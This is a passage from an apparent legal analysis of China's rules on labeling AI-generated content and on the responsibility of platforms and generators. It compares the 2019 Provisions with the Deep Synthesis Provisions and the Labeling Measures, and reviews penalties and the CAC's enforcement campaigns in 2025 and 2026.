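Article 4 of the Measures requires visible labels on the output of the services that Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions covers. Article 5 requires the technical mark in Article 16 of the Provisions to be a hidden label in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored inside the file), with the provider's name or code and a content number. Neither Article 4 nor Article 5 of the Measures can be applied without the Provisions.

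The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the details. A written label on an image or video must include "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", plus a word for "generated" or "synthesized". It goes at an edge or corner, in characters at least 5 percent as high as the picture's shortest side. On a video, it must appear in the opening frames and last at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Digital watermarks, which are hidden in the content itself rather than in the metadata, are optional.

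Platforms that distribute content have their own duties under Article 6 of the Measures, and the strength of the warning depends on the evidence:

- If the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it is.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is synthetic.

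The platform then writes its own name or code into the metadata. Anyone who posts synthetic content must again declare it and use the platform's labeling function, as the Audiovisual Provisions required but the Deep Synthesis Provisions did not. The Measures also extend the ban on removing labels to anyone who supplies tools for malicious removal.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, said the drafters gave considerable attention to what platforms should do with uploads that lack a required label. An unnamed lawyer quoted in the same article said that metadata and watermarking technologies are still developing, and that key factors in carrying out the Measures may be how well these technologies resist tampering and whether platforms have reliable detection tools. Hidden labels seem to be the weakest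 point, because a screenshot does not keep the original file's metadata.

The official announcement, carried by zgm.cn, helps explain why the Measures cite neither of the 2019 texts as a legal basis. It describes the Measures as refining the label requirements of earlier departmental rules. The 2019 Provisions are a departmental rule but don't require labels, and the Audiovisual Provisions, which do, are not a departmental rule.

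The one likely trace of the 2019 Provisions in the standard is its definition of a distributor. The standard defines a distributor as a network information service provider that offers services for spreading online content, which is also how Article 41 of the 2019 Provisions defines a platform. The Audiovisual Provisions define their providers differently, so the 2019 Provisions may have helped to settle who must check for labels, even if the idea of labeling did not come from them.

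### Evidence on compliance

Public evidence on compliance is thin and comes mostly from the regulator and state media. In May 2026 the CAC ordered platforms to require users to choose a label before posting a short video, as Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) reported. The six choices are fictional content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion and "no label needed".

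For *六类标注必选其一* (2026), a reporter for the state broadcaster CCTV tried the upload process on 12 platforms that had been piloting the labels since March. Ten of them, including Douyin and Kuaishou, required the reporter to select a labeling option, while JD and Baidu's Baijiahao allowed posting without one. The reporter didn't test whether users label their posts accurately. Someone posting an AI video can still select "no label needed", and viewers never see that selection.

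In July the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that in about two months platforms had corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, removed 241,000 videos and penalized 21,000 accounts. It did not report how many videos were checked, so we can't calculate a compliance rate. The figures cover every kind of label. The published cases involved staged or invented scenes, such as people posing as delivery riders, and did not mention AI.

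In *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, a commentary on a state news site, Zhang Xiaowen (2026) wrote that from 14 June the major short-video platforms would not distribute AI videos without a compliant label. If so, the platforms now follow a rule close to the one the drafters dropped in 2022. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the CAC said in September that chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen had "stepped up" compliance, but the report gives no figures for labels.

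Hidden labels are harder for outsiders to check. Xiong reports in *The Label Mandate*, a personal newsletter, that Alibaba and Kuaishou have been rolling out systems to read and write the metadata. This is some evidence of investment, but it doesn't show how many files arrive with their labels intact.

### A harmless face swap under each text

Suppose a woman films herself singing badly, replaces her face with that of a famous comedian who has agreed to it, and posts the video as a joke.

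Article 23 of the 2019 Provisions does not apply, because she has done nothing illegal. Under the Audiovisual Provisions the video is "non-genuine", so she and the platform must label it, with no exception for jokes. If the platform finds the video unlabeled, it must stop transmitting it until it adds a label. She has no duty under the Algorithm Provisions, but a platform they cover must add a missing label before it continues to spread the video.

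Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the face-swapping app must add a technical mark and remind the user to get the comedian's separate consent. Whether it must also add a conspicuous label depends on how one reads Article 17. If the article applies only when this video may confuse people, an obvious parody might not need a label. If it applies whenever the service may confuse people, nearly any good face-swapping app will have to label everything. A cautious provider will take the second reading. The user does not have to add a label herself, but she must not use technical means to remove one.

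The Labeling Measures require the characters in the visible label to be at least 54 pixels high on a vertical phone video 1,080 pixels wide. A user can ask the app for a copy without the visible label, but the app must first set out the user's responsibilities in a user agreement and then keep a record for at least six months. When posting the video, the user must declare it as AI-generated.

A label can be useful even on a joke, because harmless videos do fool people. According to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an unlabeled AI clip of his "new Maybach" in August 2025. He actually drove a van worth less than a tenth as much. Many people congratulated him, and "old friends" called to ask for loans.

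## Platform responsibility for synthetic media

Under the principle of "primary responsibility" (主体责任), Chinese regulators hold a company answerable to the state for managing the content on its service. For synthetic media, this includes adding labels, noticing when they are missing and answering for fakes that get through. Primary responsibility differs from liability in a private lawsuit because a platform can fail in it before anyone has suffered harm, simply by having no working review system.

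Article 8 of the 2019 Provisions gives platforms primary responsibility for managing information content (信息内容管理主体责任). The term is easy to miss in English because translators render it differently. Hao translates it as a platform's duties "as the information content administrator", while DigiChina uses "entity responsibility" in its version of the 2022 draft.

Later articles supply the detail that Article 8 lacks. Under Article 9, a platform needs systems for registering users, reviewing posts and comments, inspecting content in real time and handling emergencies. It must also appoint a person in charge of content and train its staff. Article 10 requires it to act on illegal and negative information, keep records and report what it finds. Articles 15 and 16 require published rules, a user agreement and a complaints channel, and Article 34 requires the platform to punish people who post illegal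 information. Under Article 31, the CAC inspects whether the platform is meeting these duties.

### Article by article

The Deep Synthesis Provisions contain counterparts to most of these duties. The table's last column compares the 2019 Provisions with the Audiovisual and Algorithm Provisions.

| Duty | 2019 article | 2022 article | What the pair shares | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
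| Internal management systems | 9 | 7 | Function, plus a few listed items | Algorithm Provisions, Article 7 |
| Handling, recording and reporting content | 10 | 10 | Wording | 2019 Provisions |
| Published rules and user agreements | 15 | 8 | Wording | 2019 Provisions |
| Complaint channels | 16 | 12 | Function | Algorithm Provisions, Article 22 |
| Graduated sanctions on users | 34 | 10 | Wording | 2019 and Audiovisual Provisions equally |
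| Industry self-discipline | 26 to 29 | 5 | Function | Algorithm Provisions, Article 5 |

In half of these rows, the Algorithm Provisions are a closer match than the 2019 Provisions. Article 7 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires systems for algorithm review, ethics review and preventing telecom fraud. All three are in the Algorithm Provisions, but none are in Article 9 of the 2019 Provisions. Article 12 gives users a way to appeal and makes providers publish time limits for replying, requirements that appear in almost the same words in the Algorithm Provisions but not in the 2019 Provisions. The article on industry self-discipline differs from its counterpart in the Algorithm Provisions almost only in the name of the companies it covers.

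The requirement to publish rules is weak evidence that the drafters drew on the 2019 Provisions. The January 2022 draft required providers to "formulate and disclose management rules and platform covenants" (制定并公开管理规则和平台公约), which is the wording of Article 15 of the 2019 Provisions. Neither the Audiovisual Provisions nor the Algorithm Provisions mention platform covenants. But the CAC had already used the clause in its 2017 rules on online chat groups, so the drafters may have simply used a stock phrase.

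Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions is better evidence. The draft only required providers to deal with illegal and negative information. The final text from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also requires them to keep records and report to the authorities, the same sequence as in Article 10 of the 2019 Provisions. The 2016 Cybersecurity Law has this sequence too, but only for prohibited information. The CAC applied all of it to negative information as well in 2019, which the Algorithm Provisions do not do directly. This is probably the closest link between the 2019 Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions on platform responsibility.

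The sanctions on users are harder to trace because both late-2019 texts include the same steps, from a warning through restricted functions to account closure. The Deep Synthesis Provisions apply them more broadly. Article 34 of the 2019 Provisions covers people who post illegal information, while Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions covers users connected with either illegal or negative information. Someone who asks an image generator for a vulgar but lawful picture could therefore lose their account under the 2022 rules, even if they never post it.

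The 2022 provisions omit some of the 2019 duties. They do not require deep synthesis providers to name a person in charge of content, publish an annual report on content governance or keep credit scores for user accounts.

### A phrase lost in revision

Article 21 of the draft also echoed the 2019 Provisions. It required the CAC's offices at all levels to inspect how providers fulfilled their "primary responsibility for managing deep synthesis information content". Apart from the words "deep synthesis", the same phrase appears in Articles 8 and 31 of the 2019 Provisions. The rest of Article 21, on correcting problems by a deadline and giving inspectors technical and data support, is close to Article 28 of the Algorithm Provisions, so the drafters seem to have combined the two sources.

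In the final Article 21, the CAC, the telecom authorities and the police "supervise and inspect" deep synthesis services. The only primary responsibility left is the one for information security in Article 7, which was already in the draft. The change may have been made because the draft gave supervision to the CAC alone, while the final text shares it with two other authorities, whose work "managing information content" would have described too narrowly. Article 10 became more demanding in the same revision, so providers did not escape any content duties.

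### From spreading content to making it

The larger change is that the 2022 provisions place duties on services that generate content, while the 2019 provisions place them on services that spread it.

Take a website where people type a description and download a picture. It has no public feed, and users cannot see each other's work.

Under the 2019 Provisions, the picture site is probably not a platform, because giving a file to the one person who asked for it is hardly "spreading" it. However, a guide to ChatGPT's legal position by the law firm Zhong Lun (2024) classified the chatbot, for telecom licensing, as closer to an information publishing and delivery platform than to a search service, while noting that it also takes part in producing the information. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to the picture site. But a licensing category does not settle what a word means in a content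 rule, and even if the site were a platform, the 2019 Provisions contain no express duty to check private prompts.

Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a site that generates pictures from users' prompts is clearly a provider. It must verify its users' identities and check both the prompt and the picture. If either contains illegal or negative information, the site must deal with it, keep a record, report the matter and take measures against the user. These duties apply even if nobody but the user has seen the picture.

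Other duties fit the site badly. Article 11 requires it to refute false information that people spread using its service, but it has no readers who would see a correction. Article 12 requires a channel for complaints from the public, who can't see what the site produces until someone posts it elsewhere. These duties make more sense for an app that both generates and hosts content, such as ByteDance's Maoxiang, or Catbox. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) describes it as an app where users create and share AI characters and stories.

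### Duties without a 2019 source

Much of the Deep Synthesis Provisions has no counterpart in the 2019 Provisions at all:

- **Technical supporters.** These companies have duties of their own, mainly on data, algorithms and filing.
- **App stores.** Under Article 13, a store must check whether a deep synthesis app has completed its security assessment and filing, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules.
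- **Training data.** Article 14 requires providers and technical supporters to keep training data secure and to follow data protection rules if it includes personal information.
- **Consent.** A company that offers face or voice editing must prompt users to tell the person being edited and get that person's separate consent.
- **Algorithm filing.** The filing duty in Article 19 also covers technical supporters.
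- **Security assessments.** Article 15 requires them for tools that edit faces and voices or generate sensitive objects and scenes, in addition to the assessments under Article 20.

The draft Deep Synthesis Provisions counted technical supporters as providers, so a company that only licensed a voice-cloning model would have had to review the prompts and recordings of its customers' users. The final text made technical supporters a separate party and left them out of Article 10, which contains the review duty.

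In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI rules, Han Kun lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) advise companies to go a little further on consent than a prompt, by building a separate consent step, such as a pop-up, into the editing process. But a pop-up can't show that the person in the picture agreed to anything.

### Penalties

Neither the 2019 nor the 2022 Provisions have much of a penalty system of their own. Article 35 of the 2019 Provisions refers to the Cybersecurity Law, the 2000 Measures and other higher law for penalties on platforms that mishandle illegal or negative information. Article 37 covers weaknesses in a platform's systems, rules or complaints channel. It gives the local CAC office the same powers it has over negative information in prominent spots, up to ordering the platform to stop updating.

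Article 22 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions refers every violation to higher-level laws and calls for heavier punishment where the consequences are serious. As a preventive measure, Article 21 lets the authorities require a company to suspend updates, new registrations or other services if they find a considerable security risk.

The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026, sets the most important fines. An operator that fails to stop and remove prohibited information can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The range rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan if the operator refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, and to between 2 million and 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially serious. In serious cases, the authorities can also close the service or revoke its license.

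These fines apply only to information prohibited by laws or administrative regulations, and most negative information is not prohibited in this way. A provider that lets through a vulgar image has broken Article 10, but higher law may not provide a fine for this. The January 2022 draft would have filled this gap. Where higher law set no penalty, the CAC could have issued a warning and suspended the business until it corrected the problem. If the provider refused or the case was serious, the CAC could also have imposed a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The drafters dropped these penalties, so the duty to filter negative information is broader than the power to fine companies for neglecting it. A company that depends on the CAC's goodwill for its filings may still feel pressure to comply.

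### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CAC mostly enforces these rules through campaigns. SLW's *China Launches Special Campaign* reports that it began a three-month campaign against AI misuse on 30 April 2025, with a first phase covering illegal AI apps and labeling and a second covering rumors, pornography and other harmful uses. The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that by 20 June the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 items. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the CAC announced action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabeled AI content.

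The clearest case against companies that make the tools came on 28 April 2026, when the CAC announced that ByteDance's video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng had failed to label AI content properly. Reuters reported that the authorities had summoned, warned and penalized those responsible, but the CAC gave no details. According to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026), the CAC cited rules including the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI and the Labeling Measures. The Deep Synthesis Provisions are not among these three, though the CAC may have cited other rules. They still matter to the case because the Labeling Measures depend on them.

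Two days later the CAC announced another campaign, this time for four months, which CGTN's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) described as covering disinformation, harm to minors and low-grade "digital swill". The results came in two parts:

| | Phase one (reported 6 July 2026) | Phase two (reported 2 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak review and filtering, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
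| Items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalized | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Services dealt with | Over 14,000 AI products | Over 2,400 websites and apps |

The first phase was closer to the Deep Synthesis Provisions because it concerned how companies build and run AI services. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's July 2026 digest, *人工智能月刊*, Huawei's app store added a special check of filings and labels for generative AI, similar to what Article 13 requires of app stores.

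The second phase looked more like ordinary platform governance. Six of the seven groups of cases in the CAC's September notice involve accounts on services such as Douyin, Kuaishou and WeChat. These accounts had posted fake disaster scenes, face-swapped celebrities and videos of children being hurt, among other things. Only the last group concerns generators. Several services hosted AI characters whose cover images, profiles or generated dialogue contained pornography or other material harmful to minors. The CAC wrote that this "seriously damages the online ecosystem", using the vocabulary of the 2019 Provisions. It listed warnings, fines, removal from stores and closure as penalties for services that refused to make corrections.

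On 6 November the CAC reported a further drive against AI impersonation of public figures, with more than 47,000 items removed and 3,961 accounts penalized. Some accounts had cloned celebrities' faces and voices to sell goods, and others had invented a story that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. In the notice, the CAC promised to press platforms harder on their primary responsibility, but it did not name the tools that made the fakes or say whether anyone had punished the companies behind them.

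Neither notice cites a regulation. Both use the phrase "according to law and agreement" (依法依约) to describe how accounts were dealt with, and that phrase appears in both Article 34 of the 2019 Provisions and Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The notices therefore don't show how often the CAC applies either text. They do suggest that the CAC still relies heavily on the companies that host fakes, even though it has had rules for the companies that generate them since 2023.

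### Do duties for hosts suit generators?

Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether rules for content hosts can simply be extended to generative AI services. A Renmin University working group set out the case against doing so in *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a generative AI service falls between the two established types of online company. A company that supplies its own content must check it and is normally at fault if it causes harm. A host has no general duty to check what users post, and is normally liable only if it knew or should have known of the problem and did nothing. A chatbot company does not write each answer, but it does more than store other people's words.

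They add that existing rules mostly deal with content after it appears, which works poorly when a model can produce harmful material in bulk and nobody can fully explain why it does. The abstract of *人工智能生成内容标识制度的逻辑更新与制度优化*, an article on AI labeling, similarly describes the system built for user-generated content as having failed, and calls for developers and providers to take on content safety duties.

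These objections are more persuasive about civil liability than about the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 10 requires providers to review prompts and outputs, so their duties begin before a fake circulates. Yang and colleagues themselves cite the Provisions as an example of rules written specifically for generation.

Their proposals are more of a challenge. They would create a separate legal category for generative AI providers, with duties that depend on what each company can control. Only a company that trained its own model can change the training data, and one that sells access to app developers usually can't monitor users the way a company serving the public directly can. The Deep Synthesis Provisions partly reflect such differences by separating technical supporters from providers, but a small app built on a rented model has the same duties under Article 10 as the largest AI company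 in China.

One argument for extending the old rules is that courts have already done so. In a dispute over AI-generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, the Hangzhou Intermediate Court adapted the way courts assess fault in ordinary online services. It considered the nature of the service, the state of the technology, the cost of safer designs, the measures available and the effect on the industry. Yang and colleagues treat this as useful experience, so even they want new rules to draw on the old ones.

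Extending the 2019 duties to synthetic media also suits the way China makes AI rules. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a pattern of "rapid, targeted regulatory responses to concrete problems" rather than one overarching law. Regulators working this quickly have good reason to reuse duties that companies already know how to carry out.

Duties written for hosts carry over well to generator providers when content is unlawful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, because the provider can refuse to generate it. They carry over less well when the harm depends on how the content is used. A realistic picture of a burning factory, for example, could be for a film or a hoax. A host can more easily tell which because it sees the caption and the audience, but the generator's provider has to guess or refuse.

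Article 9 of the CAC's 2023 interim measures on generative AI makes providers bear the responsibility of a "producer of online information content" (网络信息内容生产者), a term from the 2019 Provisions. The company behind a chatbot is therefore responsible for its output as an author would be, in addition to having a host's duty to police its users.
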